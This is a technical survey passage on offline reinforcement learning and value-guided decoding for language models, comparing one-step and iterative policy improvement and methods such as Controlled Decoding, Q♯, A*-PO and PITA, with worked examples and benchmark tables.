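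Greedy one-step improvement, which always takes the action with the highest $Q^\mu$, therefore picks B and earns 0.5. The new policy would also write a good ending after A every time, up from 10% of the time, but it never begins with A. If the learner re-estimated the values for this new policy, A would be worth 1, and a second improvement would choose it. With exact values, $k$ rounds of greedy improvement make the last $k$ tokens of every answer optimal. A 500-token answer could need up to 500 rounds, though far fewer are usually enough.

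The second estimate uses less data than the first. 500 recorded answers show how $\mu$ does after A, but only the 50 that end well show how the improved policy would do. If an answer contained five such choices in a row, only about one recorded answer in 100,000 would match the improved policy's choice all five times.

### Why small steps are safe

The lemma averages over the prefixes that $\pi$ reaches, whereas the data contain the prefixes that $\mu$ reached. A learner can substitute $\mu$'s prefixes and hope that the difference is small. In the two-token example we can calculate it. Let $\pi$ choose A with probability $p$ and, after A, the good ending with probability $g$. The estimated gain over $\mu$ is

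$$0.15 - 0.4p + 0.5g,$$

and the true gain is larger than this by exactly $(p-0.5)(g-0.1)$, the product of the two changes in probability. Raising each probability by 0.1 produces an error of only 0.01. For the greedy policy, which has $p=0$ and $g=1$, the estimated gain is 0.65 and the true gain is 0.2. The estimate credits the policy with better endings after A, at the frequency with which $\mu$ wrote A, but the new policy never writes it.

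Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, take a general version of this guarantee from earlier work on cautious policy updates. Write $\bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) A^\mu(s,a)$ for the average advantage of the new policy's choice in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\mu}}\left[\bar A(s) - \frac{2\gamma \max_{s'}|\bar A(s')|}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

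Here $d^\mu$ is the distribution of states that $\mu$ visits, $\gamma < 1$ is a discount on later rewards, and the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. As $\pi$ approaches $\mu$, both the largest average advantage and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ go to zero. Their product shrinks faster than $\bar A$, so a small enough step towards better actions improves the policy's value. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, so the guarantee weakens for long tasks.

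Replacing the distance with a KL divergence gives a penalised objective much like the one in RLHF. Brandfonbrener and colleagues maximise such an objective, but tune the penalty instead of using the very large multiplier from the bound. They know of no similar guarantee for repeated improvement on fixed data. The one-step guarantee covers only improvement over $\mu$, so a policy can satisfy it and still be far from optimal. In the two-token example, a cautious learner writes B slightly more often, which improves on $\mu$ but moves away from the best answer.

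### The evidence for stopping after one step

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested one-step improvement on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots and a robotic hand. They trained one network to estimate $Q^\mu$ and another to imitate $\mu$. Then they improved the policy once, in one of three ways: by sampling several actions from the imitation network and taking the one with the highest $Q^\mu$, by maximising $Q^\mu$ minus a KL penalty, or by imitating the recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage.

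On 10 of 16 datasets, the best of three one-step methods beat the best earlier result from methods that improve the policy repeatedly. On two of those 10, every method scored close to zero, so the wins mean little. Taking the best of three also favours the one-step methods somewhat, although the earlier result was itself the best of several.

A second experiment was a fairer test because it used the same code and KL-penalised update for every method. One version improved the policy once, another alternated five times between improving the policy and re-estimating its value, and the third took small steps of both kinds throughout training. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

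| Robot and data | One step | Five rounds | Continual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
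| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy. On these data and the mixtures with expert data, one step of improvement did better than repeated improvement or practically matched it every time. On random data, repeated improvement did better for two of the three robots, though all the resulting policies were poor.

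To find out why repetition failed, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies during training and fitted new value functions for them from scratch, on fresh data from $\mu$. The errors of these new value functions tended to grow as the policies moved away from $\mu$, so the distance alone makes evaluation harder. But only the value functions from the training run systematically overestimated, so reusing the same data caused additional damage.

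A simple model explains the damage. Suppose the data and network produce a fixed error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ at each step, whichever policy is being evaluated. A policy's estimated value is then its true value plus the expected sum of these errors along its path, as if the errors were extra rewards. Each round of improvement produces a policy that collects more of this false reward, which is usually largest where the data are sparse. In RLHF, a policy that exploits errors in a fixed reward model fails in much the same way.

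Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a 15-by-15 grid. One corner gives a reward of 1, and the squares along two walls give noisy rewards that average $-0.5$. When the recorded policy moves optimally 20% of the time and randomly otherwise, one step of improvement often does better than several, because a few bad squares look good by chance and further steps spread the error. When the recorded policy instead heads away from the rewarding corner 20% of the time, several steps do much better than one. The data then give better estimates of the rewards on the noisy squares, and the recorded policy's value function, $Q^\mu$, carries less information about the distant reward.

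Gulcehre and colleagues ran similar tests on games. Their Behaviour Value Estimation (BVE) trains with the SARSA target and picks the highest-valued action only at deployment. The full method adds a ranking penalty, which lowers the value of any other action valued close to or above the recorded one and is weighted more heavily on successful episodes. On 37 Atari games, the full method outperformed all the earlier offline methods in the comparison.

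However, the ranking penalty accounts for much of that result. In a separate test on nine games, plain BVE and a standard form of Q-learning had similar median scores on the full data, and adding the penalty improved both. Plain BVE did better than Q-learning when Gulcehre and colleagues reduced the amount of data. Q-learning then severely overestimated values and scored much worse, while BVE's overestimation stayed orders of magnitude smaller. BVE also outperformed the earlier methods on four tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments in which the player sees only part of the world. Each dataset had 300 million recorded steps, so even a large dataset can leave many situations uncovered.

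In one of their grid examples, a random policy has an expected return of $-9.5$, one exact step of improvement raises it to 42.16, and the optimum is 42.36. They also prove that one greedy step on the exact $Q^\mu$ is optimal if transitions are deterministic, episodes are finite, the only reward comes at the end and takes one of two values, and $\mu$ has some chance of getting the higher reward from every state where that is possible. From any such state, the greedy policy picks an action after which $\mu$ would sometimes get the higher reward, so that reward stays within reach at every step and the policy must have earned it when the episode ends.

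Text generation with right-or-wrong rewards meets the structural conditions, but the two-token example doesn't, because B earns a third level of reward, 0.5. The result is much weaker when $Q^\mu$ is estimated. On a hard problem, $\mu$'s chance of success might be one in a million after the best next token and zero after the others, a difference too small to detect with any realistic dataset.

### When several steps win

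In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which repeated improvement beats a single step. The data must cover every state and action that the optimal policy visits with more than negligible frequency. The behaviour policy must also leave large advantages unused, as a noisy or weak policy does. Under these conditions, they prove a lower bound on the gain from $k$ steps over one. The bound is a term that grows with $k$ and with the size of the remaining advantages, minus a statistical error that shrinks with more data. The gain is greatest in long tasks. Their analysis doesn't cover values approximated by a neural network, where the failures above arose.

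Their experiments agree with the theory. On seven Atari games with data from an imperfect expert, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, did significantly better than the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. If anything, the comparison favoured the one-step method, because Kumar and colleagues tuned it by playing the games. These results are consistent with the robot results, since both groups found that repeated improvement helps when the data are varied and leave much room for improvement. A single step works better when the data are narrow and come from a fairly good policy.

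Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to stitching, or combining the good parts of different trajectories. For example, a robot that reached a doorway in one trajectory and went from the doorway to the goal in another can learn the whole route. Text offers much less opportunity for stitching, because recorded answers never rejoin once they diverge. If every prefix has a separate value, a maximum target can at most find the best recorded answer to each prompt. Any further gain would depend on the network treating two different prefixes as equivalent positions.

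Implicit Q-learning, the expectile method of Kostrikov and colleagues, gets the effect of several improvement steps without evaluating actions outside the data. At $\tau = 0.5$ it learns $Q^\mu$, which makes it a form of one-step improvement. As $\tau$ approaches 1, its values approach the best achievable within the data. A higher $\tau$ gives good endings more weight at every token, and this effect accumulates as the method propagates values back to the prompt. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage.

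Between these extremes, the result depends on how finely the text is split into tokens. In the two-token example, A's 10% chance of a reward of 1 comes from a single choice, and its value at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.5. If the same 10% comes from two successive choices, each with probability 0.316, the expectile is applied twice and the value is 0.65. The KL-regularised optimal value would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the distribution of final rewards. The value learned with an intermediate expectile is therefore neither $V^\mu$ nor the optimum for a known penalty.

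### Several policy updates with one critic

In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) use "one step" differently. They keep an existing algorithm's value learning and change only how the policy uses the values. One step means training one policy that stays close to the recorded actions. Their alternative is a chain of up to four policies, where each later policy stays close to the one before it and only the last is deployed. The critic need not estimate $Q^\mu$ in either case. Of their two base algorithms, TD3+BC has a critic that evaluates the actions of the first policy in the chain, while implicit Q-learning uses only recorded actions.

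Choi and colleagues ran TD3+BC on nine D4RL walking and running tasks over a wide range of total step sizes, which set how strongly the values can pull the policy away from the data. The single policy averaged 66.6 points with small steps, 41.9 with intermediate steps and 19.3 with large steps. The chain of four averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4, so it is much less sensitive to a badly chosen step size. When they chose the step size on two robots and tested it on the third, the difference between the two methods was small, 78.4 against 74.8, and the chain did worse on HalfCheetah.

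The experiment also doesn't show that keeping each policy close to the previous one causes the gain. In a control that kept all the later policies close to the first one instead, the average result was about the same. Splitting the step also makes the first policy more cautious, which changes the critic's targets. With critics from implicit Q-learning, longer chains helped on some tasks and collapsed on others.

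For language models, a fixed critic limits what such chains can do. If the policy can take any distribution over tokens, the best KL-penalised step weights each token's probability by $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, as before. A second step with the same $Q$ and $\eta$ applies the same weights again, so the two steps together are equivalent to a single step with half the penalty. In the two-token example, two steps with $Q^\mu$ at $\eta = 0.1$ lower A's probability from 50% to 1.8% and then to 0.03%. Further steps with the same $Q^\mu$ make the policy more confident in the wrong first token, and only a new value estimate could reverse the ranking.

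### Learning the optimal value from preferences

The methods so far assume recorded rewards, but preference data contain only comparisons. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) proposes Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), which aims to learn a near-optimal policy from such data. PVO first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to pairs of trajectories from $\mu$ (in text, a trajectory is a complete answer). Comparisons show how the total rewards of two trajectories differ, but they don't guarantee that $\hat r$ is accurate at any single step, where its errors can be large. PVO therefore fits the value function to differences in total reward instead of using the usual step-by-step TD loss.

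For a candidate value function $f$, they calculate the rewards that would make $f$ optimal. In text, the total for an answer $y$ is

$$r_f(y) = \sum_t \Big[f(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a'} f(s_{t+1},a')\Big],$$

where the maximum counts as zero after the last token. The value alignment loss adds up, over pairs of answers,

$$\Big(\big[r_f(y_1) - r_f(y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

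The maximum makes $Q^*$ the target instead of $Q^\mu$. In the two-token example, $Q^*$ implies totals of 1 for A with the good ending, 0 for A with the bad one, and 0.5 for B, which match the true rewards. $Q^\mu$ implies 0.1 for A with the good ending and 0.5 for B, a difference of −0.4 when the true difference is 0.5. If we replaced the maximum with an average over $\mu$'s next tokens, $Q^\mu$ would fit perfectly.

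However, the loss doesn't determine the level of the values at each prefix. If we add 5 to the values of both endings after A, every total stays the same, because the extra 5 is added once through the ending and subtracted once through the maximum. For text, a perfect fit to all possible pairs determines only how much worse each token is than the best alternative at the same prefix. That is enough to choose the next token, but the values needn't predict the final reward and can't by themselves be used to compare two different prefixes.

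Kang and Oh prove that PVO finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal using a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times under the $1/\varepsilon^4$ bound for their earlier method. The proof assumes that the function classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the action values of every policy. It also assumes that the data adequately cover what other policies do. Coverage is measured by a preference version of the concentrability coefficient, which reflects how much more often another policy does something than it appears in the data.

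Coverage is hard to achieve for text. According to Kang and Oh, earlier work proved that offline learning from preferences needs coverage of whole trajectories, which for a language model are complete answers. If the best answer has 100 tokens and $\mu$ gives each a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with answer length, even when $\mu$ is right at almost every token.

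The version of PVO that Kang and Oh tested replaces the exact maximum with implicit Q-learning's expectile loss, so the chosen expectile limits how closely it approaches the best value in the data. It extracts the policy by advantage-weighted imitation. Kang and Oh report that it consistently outperformed strong baselines on simulated continuous-control tasks. Replacing the standard TD loss with the value alignment loss also substantially improved learning from preference data, which supports their case for fitting totals. In those tasks, different trajectories can pass through nearly the same physical states, which gives the network far more to generalise from than prefixes that each occur once.

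## Steering a frozen language model: the reference model's value and the optimal value

Offline learning is hard mainly because the learner can't collect new data. A developer with a language model and a reward function can avoid this problem by generating and scoring as many new answers as the budget allows. Several methods train a separate value model on scored answers from a frozen reference model, then use it to adjust the reference model's token probabilities during generation. The behaviour policy $\mu$ is then the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first such methods used the reference model's value, $Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, and later ones used the KL-regularised optimal value, $Q^*_\eta$.

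### The token-sampling rule

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, and Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, independently developed almost the same procedure. The reference model answers a set of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and a value model learns to predict the final score from each prefix. During generation, the next token comes from the distribution

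$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}, \qquad Q = Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Mudgal and colleagues write the underlying value as $V^*$, which usually denotes the optimal value. But they define it as the expected reward when the reference model finishes the answer, so it is the behaviour policy's value.

This is the steering rule from the two-token example. It gives the best distribution for a single choice because it maximises the expected value of the next token minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at that token (see the proof of the log-exponential formula). *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the same one-token problem to convert a value function into a policy during training. At $\eta = 0.1$, if one token's value is 0.1 higher than another's, the rule multiplies its odds against the other token by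 about 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 150.

The developer adds $Q/\eta$ to the scores from which the language model computes its token probabilities. Evaluating every token would take a lot of computation, so Han and colleagues evaluate only the $k$ tokens that the reference model considers most likely and give all the others the average value of those $k$. Their method needs the language model's output probabilities but not its weights, so they could also apply it to GPT-3.5 through its public interface.

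Controlled Decoding has two training targets. One is the final reward of the reference model's own answers, as in ordinary regression. The other is the value model's average prediction over all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, V(s,a),$$

where $(s,a)$ is again the prefix $s$ with $a$ appended. Because this average ignores which token the recorded answer contains next, other models can write the training answers and the target will still give the reference model's value. The writers only determine which prefixes the value model trains on. The disadvantage is that the target includes predictions for tokens that never follow the prefix in the data, although an average doesn't pick out the overestimates as a maximum would.

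Both methods did well for their time. On summarisation with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, GPT-4 preferred Value Augmented Sampling's output to the supervised model's 75% of the time and to PPO's 60% of the time. Against the best of 128 sampled answers, it won 49% of the time, and Han and colleagues estimate that it needed at most a sixth of the computation. Mudgal and colleagues also tried steering in blocks. They sampled several continuations of a fixed length, kept the one with the highest value, and repeated this until the answer ended. With up to ten times fewer candidates, this achieved the same reward as choosing among complete answers. Longer blocks also make the choice of value function less important, because less of the answer remains to be written after each one, and if a block is the whole answer, its value is its reward.

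### Why the per-token objective is narrower

RLHF maximises the whole answer's expected reward minus $\eta$ times its KL divergence. Controlled Decoding instead solves a separate problem at each prefix, weighing the next token's expected advantage against the KL divergence at that token. The token penalties add up to the same total as RLHF's penalty because, as Brown and colleagues note, the divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens.

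The two objectives make different assumptions about how the rest of the answer is written. Controlled Decoding values a token by the expected reward if the unsteered reference model writes everything after it. This is a form of one-step improvement, and it would be optimal if steering stopped after that token, but the method steers every token. The whole-answer objective values a token by the expected reward if the best steered policy writes the rest, minus the KL penalties that policy would incur. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than that of RLHF.

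Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that sampling with $Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ solves the KL-constrained problem for whole answers. This is true for the last token and approximately true under a strong penalty, but the two-token example shows that it is false in general. Their motivation fits the strong-penalty case, because they assume a pretrained model needs only a small change.

### Fitting the value again to the steered model's answers

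In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that answers from the base model alone give a poor estimate of the optimal value, because they rarely contain the prefixes that a much better policy would write. Their method, Iterative Value Refinement, starts with four sampled answers per prompt. A reward model scores each answer, and the value model learns to predict that score from every prefix. The steered model then writes new answers to the same prompts, and the value model trains on their scores in the same way. Two rounds were enough in most of their experiments.

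The second round fits the value function to the rewards of answers that the steered model both began and finished, so it learns the value of the first steered policy. This is still not the optimal value, but it can be much closer. In the two-token example with $\eta = 0.1$, the first steered policy writes the good ending after A more than 99.9% of the time, so the second round gives A a value of almost 1. Steering the reference model by this new value raises the probability of A from 1.8% to 99.3%. After subtracting the KL penalty, the new policy scores 0.70, and the optimum is 0.71. The policy chooses A slightly too often because the new value does not include the KL penalty for writing the good ending. The second round depends on the first policy writing A occasionally, which it does in about 18 of 1,000 answers.

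On a dialogue task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the answers from Iterative Value Refinement to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for regression on the base model's rewards. Liu and colleagues estimate that Iterative Value Refinement took eight times as much computation to train as either of the other methods. When they used the value model to search over blocks of text, the average reward on the dialogue task was about 2.7 for Value Augmented Sampling, 2.8 for Iterative Value Refinement without its second round, and 3.1 with it. The second round helped much less on summarisation, where it raised the average reward from 4.25 to 4.30.

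Two other experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a value model can be useful to a policy other than the one it was meant for. A value model trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the reward of 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models about as much as it raised that of the 3-billion-parameter model. In a test of resistance to harmful requests, 97.5% of a safe model's answers were safe when a value model trained with an unsafe model steered it, against 96.1% when the value model was trained with the safe model itself. The test had only 200 prompts, so the difference may be due to chance. Both results are compatible with values depending on the policy, because steering needs only a rough ranking of continuations from the same prefix, and related models may often agree on that ranking even if their success rates differ.

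### Q♯: a fixed target on changing prefixes

Zhou and colleagues aim directly at the KL-regularised optimal value. Their method, Q♯, relies on the log-exponential formula, according to which $Q^*_\eta$ depends only on the distribution of rewards that the reference model earns after a given prefix and token. The value model learns this distribution instead of its average. For right-or-wrong rewards, a single number is enough, the probability $p$ of success. For other rewards, the value model divides the possible scores into bins and predicts a probability $w_j$ for each bin with score $z_j$. The sampling rule then becomes

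$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \sum_j w_j(s,a)\, e^{z_j/\eta}.$$

The predicted distribution doesn't depend on $\eta$, so one trained value model works for any penalty.

Each training answer has a randomly chosen switching point. The current steered policy writes everything before that point, and the reference model writes the rest. The final reward becomes the training label for every prefix that ends after the switch. After each batch of answers, the value model trains on all the data collected so far, which gives a new steered policy for the next batch.

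This arrangement keeps the target fixed. Each label is a sample of the reward the reference model gets when it continues from the prefix, whoever wrote that prefix, and the formula converts the distribution of these rewards into the optimal value. Only the prefixes change between rounds, so that the value model trains on the kind of text it will see during steering. In PPO and Iterative Value Refinement, by contrast, the target changes with the policy. But Q♯ needs new answers in each round and a reward function to score them, so it can't run on a fixed set of rated answers.

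### The counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues show that steering by $Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ can fail, using a small tree with the same structure as the two-token example. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward there is 0.05. As $\eta$ approaches zero, Controlled Decoding always goes left and gets 0.1. The optimal policy goes right, picks the good ending and gets 1.

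Suppose the reference model chooses each branch half the time. Controlled Decoding then earns about 0.47 at $\eta = 0.15$, 0.44 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.17 at $\eta = 0.02$. Weakening the penalty at first raises the reward, because the policy learns to pick the good ending on the right, but weakening it further lowers the reward, because the policy stops going right. A developer who reduces the penalty to increase the reward could therefore end up with less reward.

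The second counterexample concerns divergence. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the reference model's probabilities of going left and right. Zhou and colleagues give the limiting KL divergence as $\ln(1/p_L)$ for Controlled Decoding and $\ln(1/p_R)$ for Q♯, so Controlled Decoding diverges more if the reference model rarely goes left. Their figure for Q♯ covers only the first choice and omits the $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ added by making the 5% ending certain. Over whole answers, Controlled Decoding therefore diverges more only if $p_L$ is below $1/21$, or about 5%. It can still be worse in both reward and divergence, but in a narrower range of cases.

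### Results on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. Llama models with 8 billion parameters generated the solutions, and a 1-billion-parameter value model steered them with $\eta = 0.1$. They measured accuracy using one sampled answer per problem.

| Problems and reference model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, Controlled Decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
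|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate in all four comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. A score near 45%, based on one answer to each of 500 problems, varies by about 2 points by chance. Two other features of Q♯ had effects of similar size in tests on validation problems. Replacing squared error with a loss suited to right-or-wrong outcomes added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data collection added 1.2 and 1.1. Controlled Decoding in its original form had neither. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that the optimal value is the better target.

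The difference in KL divergence is much larger, and the theory explains it. For right-or-wrong rewards, let $p_a$ be the reference model's chance of success after token $a$. Controlled Decoding multiplies the token's probability by $e^{p_a/\eta}$, and the optimal rule multiplies it by $1 + p_a(e^{1/\eta}-1)$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the second factor is nearly proportional to $p_a$ unless success is very rare. Consider two tokens that the reference model finds equally likely:

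| Chance of success after each token | Probability of the better token, Controlled Decoding | Probability of the better token, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 73% | 53% |
| 2% and 0.1% | 55% | 95% |

Controlled Decoding steers strongly where the reference model would probably succeed anyway and weakly where the choice of token matters most. A long solution can contain many tokens where success is already likely, and steering at each one adds to the divergence. The optimal policy's divergence for a whole answer never exceeds $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of solving the problem, because conditioning the reference model on success produces exactly that divergence. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, this limit is 0.69. On GSM8K validation problems, Zhou and colleagues found that reducing the penalty made Controlled Decoding's divergence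 grow so fast that its accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered model's, while Q♯ remained fairly stable.

Q♯ is not exactly optimal either. With right-or-wrong rewards and $\eta = 0.1$, the exact optimal policy has a divergence of at most about 6.7 on any problem. Q♯ averaged 7.14 and 8.69 on MATH, so errors in the learned values or the altered sampling settings must have added some divergence.

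The same 1-billion-parameter value model also steered much larger language models. On MATH, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter value model raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained only about one point.

### The star-graph test

Zhou and colleagues also used a planning task on star graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the list of connections and a goal, the model must write the path from the centre to the goal. Standard next-token training teaches it the shortcut of choosing the first node at random and following that path to the end. With five paths, this reaches the goal a fifth of the time.

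Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, report accuracies on new graphs for models based on GPT-2:

| Method | 2 paths of length 5 | 5 paths of length 5 | 3 paths of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 19.8% | 33.2% |
| Policy-gradient training (REINFORCE) | 49.2% | 13.1% | 26.0% |
| Controlled Decoding | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Q♯ | 99.9% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| PITA | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

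Steering the frozen model with a value function corrected the shortcut, while changing the model's own weights with reinforcement learning did not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers find it hard to unlearn the shortcut. Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q♯ because the reference model, once it has written the first node, follows that path to the end. The reward therefore hardly varies after the first node, and its mean, soft value and maximum are nearly equal. Results on this task show that value models can correct a bad first choice, but not which value they should estimate.

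### Using the optimal value of a prompt in training

Zhou and colleagues use optimal values during generation, whereas Brantley and colleagues use them to train the policy itself. Their method, A\*-PO, treats the whole answer as one action, so it has no value model for prefixes and needs only one number per prompt, the soft value $V^*_\eta(x)$. The first stage estimates this number from eight reference answers, using the log-exponential formula above.

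In the second stage, the current policy writes one answer per prompt, and training minimises

$$\left(\eta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(R(x,y) - \hat V^*(x)\big)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat V^*(x)$ is the estimate from the first stage. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(x,y) - V^*_\eta(x))/\eta}$. Taking logarithms shows that it makes the loss zero for every answer if the estimate is exact. PPO needs the value of a policy that keeps changing, but this target stays the same throughout training, so the developer can compute it in advance.

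The practical version departs from this theory by using $\eta = 0.5$ to estimate the value and $\eta = 0.001$ in the loss. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, the estimated value is about 0.72, so a correct answer has an advantage of about 0.28. With $\eta = 0.001$, the loss reaches zero only if the log-probability of every correct answer rises by about 280, but the total probability of correct answers can at most double.

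The mismatch does little harm because the loss is applied to fresh answers. The estimate $\hat V^*(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so its effects on the average gradient cancel. On average, the first update after sampling therefore moves the policy in the direction that improves the KL-penalised reward, whatever the estimate is. The estimate does affect the noise in that update and any further updates on the same batch. This matters in practice, since Brantley and colleagues found that training improved with more reference answers per prompt, up to about eight. It also improved as they lowered $\eta$ in the first stage from infinity, where the estimate is the reference model's average reward, to about $1/8$. Lowering $\eta$ probably helps because the policy soon becomes better than the reference model, so a more optimistic estimate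 is closer to the policy's current value.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, A\*-PO reached 76.2% on MATH problems. PPO reached 74.4% and GRPO 73.2%, and both took nearly twice as long to train. A\*-PO also had the smallest divergence from the base model, 0.078 against 0.133 for PPO. With smaller models, its accuracy was about the same as theirs. These results show that an estimate of the optimal value can replace a critic at the level of prompts. A\*-PO doesn't try to assign credit to individual tokens, so the results don't show whether the estimate could do that too.

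### Learning guidance from comparisons

The methods above need a reward for every answer. PITA, short for Preference-Guided Inference-Time Alignment, replaces it with comparisons. At each prefix, Bobbili and colleagues take the reference model's greedy continuation, which always picks the most likely token, as a fixed rival. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that one beats the other. If $P(y)$ is the probability that the answer $y$ beats the greedy answer $y_0$, then $R(y) - R(y_0) = \ln \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$. Substituting this into the formula for the soft value gives

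$$V^*_\eta(s) = R(y_0) + \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}\right)^{1/\eta} \,\middle|\, s\right].$$

The unknown reward of the greedy answer is the same for every next token at a given prefix, so it cancels when choosing between tokens. Comparisons alone are therefore enough, in principle, to find the optimal policy.

The algorithm collects data much as Q♯ does. The steered policy writes a prefix, the reference model finishes it once greedily and several times at random, and a judge compares each random ending with the greedy one. The formula requires the distribution of win probabilities, but the practical version learns only the average probability of winning after each token and uses the log-odds of that average.

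This shortcut can reverse a ranking. Suppose that after token A, a tenth of the endings beat the greedy answer 99% of the time and the rest beat it 1% of the time, while after token B, every ending beats it 30% of the time. The average win rate is 10.8% for A and 30% for B, so the practical version ranks B higher. The exact formula with $\eta = 1$ averages the odds instead, which gives 9.9 for A and 0.43 for B, so it ranks A much higher. In practice, PITA ranks tokens by how the reference model does on average, much as Controlled Decoding does.

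On GSM8K with the same Llama 3 model as before, PITA's accuracy was 77.1%, close to the 78.4% of Q♯, which had access to the correct answers. When Bobbili and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons and ran Q♯ with it, accuracy was 67.2%, below the unsteered model's 69.1%. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting a reliable reward model, whose quality varied with the amount of data. PITA's KL divergence was 6.15, compared with 2.65 for Q♯, a difference they attribute to the separate language model that supplied the comparisons. Steering by an average may also have contributed, since Controlled Decoding had a similar divergence of 6.39 with the same language model and problems.

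### How many samples a rare success needs

Methods that compute the optimal value from the reference model's answers can only use successes that the reference model achieves. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, $\eta = 0.1$, and the reference model succeeds from some prefix with probability 0.001. The true soft value is then 0.31. Eight samples contain no success 99.2% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise they almost always contain exactly one success, which gives an estimate of 0.79. The chance that $n$ samples contain at least one success is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 50% at 693 samples and 95% at 2,995.

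An accurate estimate can need far more. For large $n$, the standard error of the estimated soft value is approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(e^{1/\eta}-1\big)}{1 + p\,\big(e^{1/\eta}-1\big)}.$$

The second fraction is the standard deviation of $e^{R/\eta}$ divided by its mean. With $p = 0.001$, the formula gives:

| $\eta$ | True soft value | Samples for a standard error of 0.01 |
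|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 6,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 25,000 |

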